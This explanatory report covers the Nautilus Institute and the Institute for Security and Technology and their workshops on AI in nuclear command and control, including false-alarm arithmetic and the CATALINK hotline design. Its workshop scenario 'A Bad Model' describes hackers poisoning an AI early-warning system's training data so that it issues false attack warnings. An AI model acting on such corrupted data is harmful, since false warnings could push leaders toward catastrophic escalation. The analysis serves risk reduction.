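# The Nautilus Institute, Technology for Global Security and the Institute for Security and Technology: their work on AI and nuclear command and control

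## The organisations and how Technology for Global Security became the Institute for Security and Technology

In 2018 two Californian nonprofits, the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability and Technology for Global Security (T4GS), began convening expert workshops on how new technologies affect the control of nuclear weapons. These technologies included artificial intelligence, social media, cyberwarfare and quantum computing. In mid-2020 T4GS renamed itself the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST has continued with a crisis hotline for national leaders and with studies of AI, while Nautilus has continued working on nuclear weapons with other partners.

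### What nuclear command, control and communications does

The workshops dealt with nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* (2021), Peter Hayes, the director of Nautilus, gives a working definition of NC3 as the combination of people, hardware and software that lets commanders receive data and advice, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states share no official definition, and some may not use the term. The US Department of Defense lists five functions, which can be grouped fairly easily into three: warning of an attack, supporting a decision and transmitting the order.

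In the American system, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Radars, which work on a different physical principle, then confirm the launch if it is within range, and long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States help to identify the target. Staff at several command centres check the signals for false alarms. The president confers with advisers, and any order then travels by landline, undersea cable, relay aircraft, satellite or radio, including frequencies that penetrate the upper layer of the ocean to reach submarines. Nobody designed all this as a single system. A US general counted 107 separate systems in 2017, and a specialist at a workshop in January 2019 put the number as high as 160, depending on who counts and how.

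Nuclear command and control must ensure that weapons always work when a legitimate commander orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call measures that serve the first aim positive control and measures that serve the second negative control. The two can conflict. A coded lock on a warhead makes theft or unauthorised use harder, but it also adds a step that can fail in wartime. Letting field commanders launch if the capital is destroyed makes retaliation more certain but increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake.

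Hayes writes that analysts mostly assumed more NC3 is automatically better, since better control of either kind looks like a gain. He objects that each adversary's sensors pick up the other's alerts and communications, so a change in one command system affects the other, and a state that fears losing its command network to a first strike has a reason to strike first. If Hayes is right, an engineer cannot judge an improvement to one country's NC3 by looking at that country alone. This is the main intellectual reason for studying the subject across countries, as the workshops did.

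AI could be used in any of the three jobs. In warning, software could classify what the sensors detect faster than human analysts can. In decision support, it could sort a flood of reports or suggest options to a leader. In transmission, it could find faults in a network and route messages around damaged links. Each use can fail in its own way. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), the partners' report on the January 2019 workshop, lists dangers of emerging technologies, including counterfeit evidence of a strike and the deception of systems that interpret data or support decisions. None of these uses lets a machine decide to launch, but software that mislabels what the satellites have seen can still make a leader more likely to order a launch.

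### The partners and what each brought

Nautilus, the older organisation, dates from 1992 and has its office in Berkeley. For most of its existence it worked on Korea, regional energy supply and the environment. Its *History* page lists a wind-power project in a North Korean village, a daily information service on Asian security and a long campaign to open up American nuclear planning through the Freedom of Information Act. Freedom of information requests are useful for studying NC3 because governments keep most of the detail secret. Hayes's 2021 paper, for example, reproduces a US Air Force diagram that Nautilus obtained through such a request.

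Hayes co-founded the Nautilus Institute, and its *Staff* page still lists him as executive director. He received a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1988 and wrote or edited several books on nuclear weapons in the Pacific and Korea. The profile *About Peter's Work* (2000), which the MacArthur Foundation published when it gave him a fellowship, singles out his nongovernmental diplomacy with North Korea.

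The US Internal Revenue Service granted T4GS charitable status with effect from 13 October 2015. For its first public project, Technology for Global Security (2016) announced a contest in April 2016 to design a way for countries to verify confidentially that their nuclear weapons and materials were secure. It hoped to raise $1 million in prize money. The project had little to do with command systems. It was modelled on the open competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, and on the US military's races for driverless cars. The idea was that engineers around the world, checking one another's work in public, could solve a security problem better than any single government. The same idea reappeared four years later in a paper by the cryptologist Thomas Berson, published by the Nautilus Institute, on what the encryption competition could teach the builders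 of NC3 components.

Philip Reiner led T4GS through the years of the joint workshops. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Philip Reiner* page, he had been senior director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff and a civil servant in the Pentagon's policy office, and had also worked for the defence contractor Raytheon, where he contributed to units for electronic warfare and remote sensing. An older profile from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists him as executive director of T4GS and a former White House director for Pakistan. IST now calls him its chief executive and co-founder. The 2016 press release does not mention him; it names Devabhaktuni Srikrishna as a co-founder, a title IST later also gave to Leslie DeWitt.

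The third regular partner was the Preventive Defense Project at Stanford University, under William Perry, US secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997. Before the workshops, Perry had chaired the judges of the 2016 contest, when T4GS described itself as inspired by his work and that of George Shultz, a former secretary of state. Deborah Gordon of the Stanford project wrote the 2019 synthesis report with Hayes, Reiner and the rapporteur, Binoy Kampmark of Nautilus.

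The records suggest a division of labour, though no document sets one out. Nautilus had the scholarly network, a publishing series and the grants; T4GS had contacts among technologists and former officials; and the Stanford project had Perry's standing and a base on the campus where the January 2019 workshop met. There is no known formal agreement between Nautilus and T4GS. Nautilus uses "partners" on its *Network* page for any organisations that collaborate with it on projects, and these changed from project to project. A firm called N2 Collaborative joined for the 2018 workshop, and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American foundation, took part in the hotline workshop. It is therefore safer to describe the work as jointly convened projects than as an alliance.

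### Who paid, and how the reports came out

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation of Chicago paid for the January 2019 workshop. According to its page *Nautilus Institute*, the foundation gave Nautilus $150,000 in 2016 for an exploratory study of the American command system. It gave $600,000 over two years in 2017 for an expert group to draft an international code of conduct on NC3, and $50,000 in 2018 to look for remedies to the danger that false reports on social media might mislead early warning systems. The three grants, all to Nautilus, totalled $800,000. The 2017 grant probably covered the workshop, which fell within its term, but the foundation does not tie the event to a particular award.

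Nautilus and T4GS both published the results. The synthesis report exists in two editions with the same text, one in Nautilus's series of special reports, dated 5 May 2019, and one from T4GS, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), dated 6 May. Each carries its publisher's own disclaimer that the views are not official policy. The partners planned to follow the report with 29 specialist papers. One of the first was *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019), by the Yale professor Paul Bracken. Both organisations issued it at the same time under an open licence, with a podcast in which Hayes and Reiner talked to Bracken. A paper that appears on both websites therefore counts as one piece of evidence.

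### The relaunch of 2020

T4GS changed its name at the end of the most productive period of the partnership. In *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (30 July 2020), it announced that it would relaunch that day as the Institute for Security and Technology. It traced its beginnings to "a small group of national security professionals and California-based entrepreneurs" four years earlier, and attributed the change to a 2019 consultation in which it had asked contacts in industry, government and civil society what they most needed from it. They wanted more venues that people could trust, the right experts in the room rather than the same groups every time, and someone to follow a cause through from the first idea to its implementation.

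The new structure matches this fairly closely. T4GS had described itself as a loose structure built around specific problems. IST would have a Policy Lab for research and recommendations, a Tech Works where engineers and security specialists would build prototypes of solutions, and a Network for Global Security to maintain the relationships on which both relied. The Tech Works is the part most relevant to the nuclear projects, because it committed the organisation to building things as well as writing about them. It already had a candidate for prototyping in CATALINK, the hotline design that came out of the joint workshops. The account of the consultation is IST's own, and it includes neither the number of people asked nor any conflicting answers.

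A launch event followed on 4 August. The event page of the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) lists speakers including Joseph Votel, a retired general who had led US Central Command; Sarah Sewall, a former under secretary of state; Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike; and Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist. Only some of this concerned nuclear weapons. The organisers said that the new form would let them address "a broader range of evolving technology and security challenges", while their values stayed the same. Two days later the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) named a Strategic Advisory Board of seven. Its members included Votel, Sewall and two people from the early days, DeWitt and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who had been a judge for the 2016 contest.

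The Institute for Security and Technology did work on a broad range of subjects. Its archive of announcements shows a digital security fellowship within two weeks of the relaunch, a task force on ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) in December 2020, and a report by the task force, which had more than 60 members, in April 2021. Cybersecurity dominated the announcements for a time, and new funding came with it, including $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation's cyber programme for 2022.

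Much else carried over. Reiner stayed in charge, the hotline project continued, and IST's archive holds the T4GS edition of the 2019 synthesis report, which still carries the old name. IST is also the same legal entity, and the tax number it gives to donors today, 47-5677755, is the one in the 2015 exemption. In September 2026 IST reorganised again and moved its work on AI in NC3 and on the hotline into a new Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, named after the two statesmen whom T4GS had named as its inspiration in 2016. In the announcement by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Perry said he was grateful that IST was "taking the baton".

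IST's current web pages can mislead on dates. The 2026 announcement gives the founding year as 2017, but T4GS had issued a press release a year earlier. The *Careers* page gives 2020, which is when the organisation took its current name. The page *Social Media Storms and Early Warning Systems* says "IST" co-hosted a workshop in 2018, when the organisation was still called T4GS, and the 2019 synthesis report cites the workshop under that earlier name. T4GS and IST are legally the same body, but a reader who takes the page literally may count T4GS as an additional partner.

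### Nautilus and IST after 2020

The last major joint report by Nautilus and Technology for Global Security appeared on 23 May 2020, two months before the relaunch. It described the hotline, and the Stanley Center was its third author. Berson's paper followed in June. Nautilus and IST have no known joint projects after 2020.

Both kept working on nuclear command, but separately. In December 2020 Hayes presented his survey of NC3 in Asia to a workshop of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts where he was research director. He published it with the network the following September. The network and Nagasaki University's centre for nuclear abolition were also partners in a 2022 book on weapons of mass destruction in the region, and in the project behind Jackson (2024), in *What Should Be Done?*, on preventing nuclear use in Northeast Asia. William Boothby,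 who wrote a paper on law and targeting for the January 2019 meeting, co-edited a commentary on the law of nuclear weapons that the Nautilus Institute lists among its books for 2025.

The two organisations' funding also separated. In 2021 MacArthur gave Nautilus $250,000 for general support, with a focus on nuclear command and control. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's page *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* records a grant to IST in June of that year for research on technological change and nuclear stability, including new trends in command and control. MacArthur, meanwhile, was leaving the field. It announced in early 2021 that its nuclear grants would end in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The loss of a common funder may have made new joint projects less likely, but the joint work had already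 paused before that announcement, and neither organisation has explained why it stopped. Hayes and Reiner may well have stayed in contact privately. But IST's publications on AI and nuclear command since 2020 are its own work, done with other partners and other money, so Nautilus should not be credited or blamed for them.

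## What the expert workshops of 2018 and 2019 found

### Social media and false alarms

The first subject of the joint workshops came from four false alarms between August 2017 and January 2018. Guam accidentally broadcast a danger warning, American military families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders, Hawaii issued a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile, and Japanese public television mistakenly warned of a North Korean missile. In *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, Hayes (2018) asked how such episodes might look to the early warning staff of a nuclear-armed adversary. He considered the fake evacuation orders the most dangerous of the four, because North Korean analysts probably treat the departure of American civilians as a sign that an attack is coming. He thanked Reiner, among others, for insight on the topic.

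The danger depends on what other information a state has. The United States can check a wave of alarming posts against its satellite and radar data and dismiss it almost immediately. A state whose radars barely reach past its own borders has little to check the posts against, and its first sign of an attack may come from social media. It may also misread the posts. Elon Musk once joked that the trail of a rocket launch was a "nuclear alien UFO from North Korea". Officials in Pyongyang might have taken this for a message from the US government, since everyone important in North Korean rocketry works for Kim Jong Un.

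Hayes doubted that social media companies could solve the problem with denials. An adversary that saw a flood of posts insisting that no attack was under way would wonder who had organised them. Removing accounts and answering false posts also takes days or weeks, while a nuclear decision can take minutes. He proposed an independent global warning system that any nuclear-armed state could use to check an alarm. It would draw on seismic monitors, small satellites, video from people near launch sites and trained observers in cities. Hayes was reasoning from incentives. He had no evidence of how North Korean analysts read Twitter, and wrote that nobody knew.

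### The October 2018 workshop

The partners discussed the question at a workshop in October 2018. *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) dates the workshop to 10 October in the version published by Technology for Global Security and to 20 October in the Nautilus Institute's version. The earlier date is more likely for a meeting in a foundation's conference room, because the 10th was a Wednesday and the 20th a Saturday.

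The organisers counted six incidents in the Asia-Pacific in which social media played a part in a nuclear-prone conflict. Three, in August 2017 and January 2018, were false alarms that people amplified online. The other three, in September, November and December 2017, concerned signs that the United States might be preparing to attack North Korea, and included the fake evacuation order.

They adopted the working hypothesis that no commander would launch because of social media alone, but that posts would have a marginal influence when the sensors gave an ambiguous picture and time was short. Technology for Global Security estimated that an American president's staff need at least 13 minutes to detect a launch, check it, brief the president and get a decision, and that the forces need another four to eight minutes to fire. Warheads from a submarine offshore could land in 10 to 15 minutes,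 and those from another continent in about 30. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, showed Twitter feeds beside missile tracks on the monitors of its operations floor, though the organisers did not know how much weight the staff gave the feeds.

The speakers drew on other fields for evidence of what online campaigns can do. Renée DiResta described how opponents of vaccination had used the platforms' ranking algorithms and targeted advertising to build a large standing audience. Brittan Heller had found that 1,631 of Twitter's 313 million accounts sent more than two thirds of the anti-Semitic tweets directed at journalists. Someone cited a study that found that 80% of gang violence in Chicago starts online or is helped by online activity. These examples show that a few organised people can reach a huge audience and sometimes cause violence, but not that trained analysts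 with classified sensors would respond as worried parents do. The participants were therefore making a forecast when they concluded that such campaigns would reach some warning staff and commanders.

Small groups then worked through four invented crises set in 2021. Each group had to find a "circuit breaker", meaning something that interrupts the flow of false or inflammatory information before it leads to war. The crisis over Taiwan ran as follows:

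1. A new government in Taiwan declares independence. China blockades the island, Taiwan fires on the Chinese forces, and American destroyers and missile submarines put to sea.
2. An American underwater drone sinks a Chinese submarine. China disables the destroyers and threatens to use nuclear weapons if anyone attacks its forces on the mainland.
3. A rumour spreads from Hong Kong that the United States has put nuclear weapons back in Taiwan and that China is about to strike them. Thousands of people leave the coastal cities.
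4. American analysts have picked up orders to fire and seen Chinese launchers disperse, and they tell Strategic Command that the rumour may have some basis. They cannot tell whether the missiles are nuclear, because China sends orders for both kinds over the same network.
5. With the help of AI analysis of the missile units, American bombers wait within range. Chinese commanders fear that AI has made an effective American strike possible, and press to strike first.
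6. A satellite detects two missiles, apparently heading for Guam and Okinawa. The CIA finds no posts from people in China who saw a launch, which could mean that censors removed them or that the satellite was wrong. The president asks for nuclear options.

In the group's circuit breaker, China first shut down hostile posts at home to show that it wanted to back down. Its leaders then sent word through trusted private contacts, including the founder of Alibaba and the Pope, that the missiles were conventional and would fall in the sea. Most of the danger in this scenario comes from a network that serves both conventional and nuclear missiles and from the lack of any working channel between the two presidents, and relatively little comes from the rumour.

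The other groups had different remedies. The group working on a crisis between India and Pakistan wanted the platforms to slow all traffic except posts from approved scientists and officials. The NATO-Russia group proposed an international body that would collect sensor data, check it and send the same findings to every nuclear power. The Korea group proposed a joint fact-finding mission. In all four cases leaders also needed a trusted way to talk to one another, which the partners later tried to provide with CATALINK. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because every group worked from a template in which misinformation drives the crisis. The international data body also closely resembles what Hayes had proposed in February.

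### The Stanford workshop of January 2019

The meeting at Stanford on 22 and 23 January 2019 dealt with the whole command system. Hayes and colleagues counted fifteen national systems worth studying: those of the nine nuclear-armed states, those of five NATO members with a part in delivering American bombs (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey), and the one that South Africa dismantled. The workshop covered ten of these, and Turkey was the only one of the five NATO members with its own paper. The first day went to national profiles, and the second to the American system and to comparisons with other tightly linked networks, such as the electricity grid. The organisers gave attendance once as fifty experts and once as about thirty plus official observers, possibly because they counted the same people differently.

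Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said at a meeting but not who said it. Officers and officials can speak more freely under the rule, but readers can't tell whether "some argued" means one person or twenty, and they can't ask the speaker for evidence. The sessions were also unclassified, and most people who study these systems do so from outside, so participants' agreement on a secret matter such as North Korea's chain of command does not show that they were right. No one measured how often anything fails. The synthesis report is good evidence of what informed people worried about and where they disagreed. Readers can rely more on the signed papers, whose reasoning and sources they can check. Hayes and colleagues also concede that the workshop did not cover communications, the third C in NC3, in depth.

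Participants discussed complexity throughout the two days and stressed that a catastrophic accident can happen even when every component works as designed. Their example was FAB-T, a family of terminals meant to serve commanders in both nuclear and conventional operations. Programmers wrote 1.3 million lines of code for it between 2002 and 2010, and reviewers noted over a hundred anomaly reports. A later evaluation found that software faults had prevented some emergency messages from reaching nuclear forces and corrupted others. Many participants liked the suggestion that engineers could build radically simpler systems if designers accepted fewer functions before anyone bought equipment.

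Bracken, who reviewed 28 of the workshop papers, argued that the more parts an organisation has, the more political leaders depend on reports from below, and the wider the gap between those reports and what happens in the field. In 1961 officers assured the new US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that American nuclear forces were reliable, safe and secure. An assistant McNamara sent to check found widespread violations of the rule that no one may handle a weapon alone, inadequate locks on the warheads, and live weapons moving freely near the border with the Warsaw Pact. Bracken would bet that the same goes on in today's newer nuclear forces, but he offers no comparable inspection from any country other than the United States.

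Bracken also saw a drift towards automatic responses, in which software detects a change in a rival's readiness and helps to raise one's own. People may resist the last step. Players in Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that included the secretary of defense, immediately discarded the option of launching on warning of an attack. Bracken would not assume that other countries would be as careful.

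### Entanglement and hacking

American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war all include attacks on an enemy's command networks, some of which also serve nuclear forces. A strike on a satellite, intended to win a conventional battle, could therefore damage a nuclear command system and look like the start of a nuclear attack. Participants wanted new American systems to have fewer shared parts, but they doubted that anyone would fully separate conventional and nuclear command networks, since there are good military reasons for sharing.

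In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) explained how hacking could start a war even between clear-headed leaders. A country deters its enemies by showing what it can do. It can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals that it has broken into an enemy's command network, the enemy will repair the network. The intruder therefore keeps the break-in secret. It expects to do well in a war, while the enemy still trusts its own weapons, so the two sides no longer agree on what either would gain by fighting. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem.

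As an invented example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both give themselves an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war, so any division that leaves each with more than 40 is better for both than fighting. But suppose the intruder secretly puts its chance at 80%. It then expects 70 from a war while its enemy still expects 40, and no division of 100 satisfies both. A nuclear war would do far more damage than this, so the intruder must also believe that its hacking has spared it most of the retaliation.

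Lindsay lists 21 routes from a cyber operation to nuclear escalation and judges four of them plausible. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous, and worries most about pairs such as North Korea and the United States, where a state with a small arsenal and weak computer defences faces a skilled attacker. He also calls all the scenarios very unlikely. He bases these ratings on his own judgment, not on data about past intrusions.

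### China, machine learning and hype

Much of the discussion of AI at Stanford concerned China. American engineers must fit new technology into decades-old equipment, whereas China has a simpler system and can build AI into it early. Participants saw evidence that China was already using AI and quantum technology to combine intelligence from many sources and to speed up remote sensing. They feared that China might use these technologies without clearly understanding their weaknesses. They did not know whether the Chinese military wanted full automation.

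In *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, one of the commissioned papers, Kania (2019) examined how China might use AI, cloud computing, fifth-generation telecommunications and quantum communications in its command system. Kania concluded that some of these could be stabilising if they gave China more confidence in that system, but that complex, untested technologies could also create new risks and make miscalculation more likely. The same technology can have both effects, because more confidence calms a crisis only if the system is reliable, and leaders are worse off trusting a faulty warning system than doubting it.

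Participants observed that machine learning remained mostly untested in real conditions, that an adversary could exploit its weaknesses, and that it behaved unpredictably outside test environments. These problems are worse in nuclear command, because the system has to work in circumstances that nobody can reproduce in peacetime. Participants repeatedly warned against hype. One contrary view was that AI and big data would very probably revolutionise warfare whatever their effect on NC3. Both views may be right, since armies often adopt technology before it is reliable.

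### Why most alarms would be false

At Stanford, someone also demonstrated a False Positives Calculator, which addresses a common error in reasoning about rare events. People hear that a sensor is 99% accurate and conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. Hayes and colleagues give no figures from the demonstration, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it raises a false alarm one time in 10,000. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. About 1% of the alarms would be real (99 of roughly 10,099). In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

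| Chance of attack that day | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

If the chance of an attack is one in a million, even a detector that never missed one would leave the chance that an alarm is real at about 1%, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold would raise it to 50%. The chance of an attack matters just as much, but sensors can't measure it, so leaders have to judge it from the political situation. A rumour could therefore do harm without affecting any sensor, by making leaders overestimate that chance. If they believe in a crisis that it is one in 1,000 when it is really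 one in a million, they will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 1%.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If two sensors each have the detection and false-alarm rates in the table's first row, an alarm from both is real about 99% of the time. But if one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, the figure drops to about 50%. Such a coincidence occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, according to Technology for Global Security, when operators mistakenly ran an exercise tape that showed a missile coming from Cuba just as a real Soviet satellite passed overhead. Posts that repeat an official false alert aren't independent either, since thousands of them may come from one mistake. The sensors' errors would also be linked if a single piece of software interpreted the data from both.

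False alarms are also common in practice. American warning staff dealt with 1,152 moderately serious ones between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. These were early checks, which the staff resolved before anyone came near a launch, so the figure is not the false-alarm rate of the whole system.

### The AI workshops with Livermore

T4GS had meanwhile been holding meetings on military AI with the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Nautilus did not convene these meetings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and International Security* traces the project to a panel discussion in Palo Alto in February 2017. The two partners held a roundtable on 29 June 2018 and a larger workshop on 20 and 21 September.

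The scientists, investors and others at the June roundtable agreed that AI was not "ready for primetime" in military use, according to Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018). A system that did well at one task could fail when the task changed slightly, and war changes constantly. Commanders could not see how a program had reached its answer. Training also required many examples of situations matched with the right response, and high-level policy decisions provide few of them. The criticism of narrow systems has dated, since general-purpose models now handle many kinds of task. The shortage of examples remains, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

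In September the participants disagreed about how much AI mattered. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018), in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, report that some thought an AI arms race had already begun. Those who worried most feared that AI could help a country find an enemy's nuclear forces and destroy them with precise conventional weapons, and that better missile defences could then stop whatever survived. A state that feared this would have reason to put its own missiles on hair-trigger alert. Other participants thought that people had exaggerated the effects of AI, at least in the near term, and pointed to unreliable data, frequent and baffling errors, and programs that worked only within tight limits.

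The sceptics had a good case about what AI could do in 2018, but it did not fully address the fear of a disarming strike. Gasser and colleagues note that such a strike was not yet feasible, but that the mere belief that an adversary was considering one could be destabilising. AI might also bring benefits by improving the signals from early warning radars and helping defenders to spot intruders in command networks. The workshop had too little direct evidence to settle which effects would prevail.

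The partners developed these questions in a February 2019 paper, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Military* says grew out of the two meetings. Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at the Livermore centre, then drew on the paper for an article in the journal *PRISM*. The workshop summaries, the paper and the article therefore belong to one line of argument and do not independently confirm one another.

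The September summary records little dispute among participants that leaders, whether democratic or autocratic, were highly unlikely to knowingly give a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons, because they would want to keep so much power for themselves. The word "knowingly" matters because faulty warning software can still sway a leader who keeps that authority. At Stanford four months later, participants discussed a Russian early warning system in which algorithms already interpret the sensor data, while a human monitors them and rarely needs to correct them.

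## The CATALINK crisis hotline: from workshop scenarios to an engineering design

### Grosse's proposal

A person who monitors a warning algorithm needs something outside the system to check it against. The other side's leader could provide this check, if there is a safe way to ask. At the Stanford workshop in January 2019, Eric Grosse, a former head of security and privacy engineering at Google, proposed building such a channel.

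Grosse (2019), in *Security at Extreme Scales*, began with Gmail, which together with related products runs on about two billion lines of code. Grosse thought its security reasonably good, but only because large teams constantly find and repair faults. Nuclear command offers no second chance, so its most critical parts should resemble a Unix computer of the late 1970s more than a modern cloud service, and be small enough for a sceptic to review. Grosse accepted that software for combining sensor data will always be complicated. A hotline only has to carry messages, so engineers can make it very simple.

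Grosse also wanted adversaries to build it together. A leader who doubts the command network has a reason to hand launch authority to officers in the field, which makes an accidental or rogue launch more likely. Grosse concluded that the United States should help its rivals build systems that "even we cannot hack into". Nuclear powers won't take anyone's word that a system is secure, so each would have to be able to inspect the code. American and other intelligence agencies would presumably dislike giving up a chance to listen in.

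### The October 2019 workshop

Nautilus, T4GS and the Stanley Center took up the idea on 21 and 22 October 2019, at a workshop that Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation hosted and the MacArthur Foundation funded. The workshop's report, the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), named the hotline CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". Participants read a pitch based on Grosse's work before they discussed scenarios. They could suggest improvements to the hotline, but they did not compare it with other remedies, such as taking missiles off alert, so their support is not evidence that a hotline is the best remedy.

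The scenario most relevant to AI was "A Bad Model". During an exercise, a NATO aircraft accidentally fires several missiles, which hit Russian missile batteries in Kaliningrad. Moscow thinks this is the start of an attempt to seize Russian territory and puts its conventional and nuclear forces on alert. An American early warning system built on layers of AI then reports a rising, unprecedented probability of a Russian counterattack. Its engineers can't work out why. Intelligence from a private company suggests that Russian hackers may have corrupted the models by tampering with their training data. More and more people suspect that the warnings are false, but nobody can prove it.

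More computing can't settle this, because the fault may lie in the system's training data. The Americans need to ask Russia what its forces are doing and explain that the strike was an accident, but there is no established channel or procedure for doing so.

Asking alone would not be enough, because a country about to attack would also deny it. In the illustrative case on false alarms, the January workshop's subject, an alarm is 91% likely to be real. If an attacker and an innocent state would both send the same denial, the figure stays at 91%. If instead an innocent state can always supply convincing evidence, such as a radar track, and an attacker could fake it one time in 20, receiving that evidence lowers the chance that the alarm is real to about a third (0.91 × 0.05, divided by that product plus 0.09). Participants suggested something similar, that leaders might send images of radar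 tracks or flight recorder data to show that an attack was an accident.

The other scenarios called for different kinds of contact:

- In "Kinetic Escalation", American and Chinese leaders want to negotiate after a naval clash near Taiwan, but neither wants to look weak by calling first.
- In "Red Sky in Morning", North Korea goes on high alert and closes its diplomatic channels, so private intermediaries must carry information to the capitals.
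- In "The Hunt Is On", the CIA has 48 hours to reach a terrorist group that may have hidden radioactive bombs in several cities.

Participants decided to design first for national leaders. Ordinary encrypted apps such as Signal would be enough for many other purposes while mobile networks still worked, and a system that depends on exchanging keys in advance is useless for contacting terrorists. This choice left part of the scenario "A Bad Model" unsolved, because it also called for a link between the officers who run the warning systems.

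### The Puck

The leader's device, called the Puck, would be a small computer that encrypts and sends short text messages, and possibly images and voice. Participants ruled out video because it needs too much data and because people from different cultures may misread each other's body language. The device would have few parts, which would leave less to check, and only one gigabyte of memory. It would run on 12 volts from a battery, generator or other supply.

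The processor would use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out. A government could design its own chip or choose an existing open design, then have it made in a factory it trusts. This would help guard against an enemy hiding a flaw in the chip that no inspection of the software would reveal.

Attackers can hide malicious code in the permanent software that starts a computer, where most security programs don't check. To guard against this, each stage of the Puck's start-up would verify the next, beginning with hardware that nobody can alter. All the source code for the proposed start-up software, Oreboot, is available, so reviewers could read all of it.

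The core of the operating system would be seL4, whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Most software becomes reliable through use, as people report faults and engineers fix them, but a hotline for nuclear war would rarely be used. As one speaker put it, "You send one packet every five years, but it had better get there." The proof covers only the core, so engineers would still have to verify the message program and trust the chip. In a follow-up paper that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2020, Adam Wick proposed that future protocols for nuclear command include a specification that a computer can run, as well as a description in words.

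CATALINK would encrypt messages with secret keys that governments had exchanged in person before any crisis. This avoids the public-key methods that quantum computers might break and gives each side some assurance about who is writing. Each sender could choose a cipher, because other countries might not want to depend solely on an American standard. For all nine nuclear-armed states to talk in pairs, they would need keys for 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). Adding the five NATO members that would deliver American bombs would raise the number to 91. Many pairs could exchange keys at one large meeting, but every pair would have to agree to this. To use the device, an operator would also need a password and a physical security key.

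### ROCCS, the relay network

The Puck would pass its encrypted message to the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System (ROCCS), a mesh network in which each relay can pass a message through whichever neighbours still work. A mesh was the only wireless network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, though ROCCS would be harder to build because it would have to carry messages across oceans during a nuclear war.

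ROCCS would use several kinds of path because each can fail. Attackers can cut cables and destroy satellites, and a nuclear explosion can block high-frequency radio for several hours. Very low-frequency radio travels far but carries little data. Shannon's law gives the maximum rate in bits per second as *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the signal's power and *N* the noise. With a band 100 hertz wide and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 100 bits per second. At that rate, a message of 500 characters would take about 40 seconds and a one-megabyte photograph about 22 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the designers settled for text as the minimum.

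The network would stay on permanently, although a Puck might be switched off. Idle equipment tends not to work when people need it, and constant encrypted traffic would also hide the moment when leaders begin to talk. The designers favoured relays at sea because they expected these to meet the least resistance from regulators and to be the most likely to survive an attack.

### Ten minutes against a missile's flight time

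The Nautilus Institute and its partners estimated that one message would take about ten minutes in the best case, with someone ready at the other end. That includes starting the Puck, typing the message, sending it over slow radio, decrypting it, doing a first translation and reading it.

T4GS had earlier estimated that detection and the decision take at least 13 of the roughly 30 minutes before a missile from another continent lands, and that firing takes another four to eight. A president who wanted to fire before the warheads landed would have at most 13 minutes to spare, or nine if firing took eight. That might be just enough for one message, but a question and an answer would take 20 minutes, seven to 11 minutes too long. A missile from a submarine offshore would arrive sooner and explode before the exchange ended.

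Staff could send a question while still checking the alarm, and the partners suggested storing translated messages in advance, such as "I intend to stand down". They gave no estimate of the time this would save. To fit into the nine to 13 minutes, each message could take no more than four and a half to six and a half minutes. A president willing to wait for proof of an explosion would have much longer. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, whom the report cites, said governments could relieve the time pressure by agreeing not to plan on launching at the first warning.

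CATALINK would therefore be most useful before anyone launches, or after a limited exchange, when leaders want to stop. "A Bad Model" fits the first case because the machine reports preparations and probabilities, and no missile is in flight yet.

### The published budget

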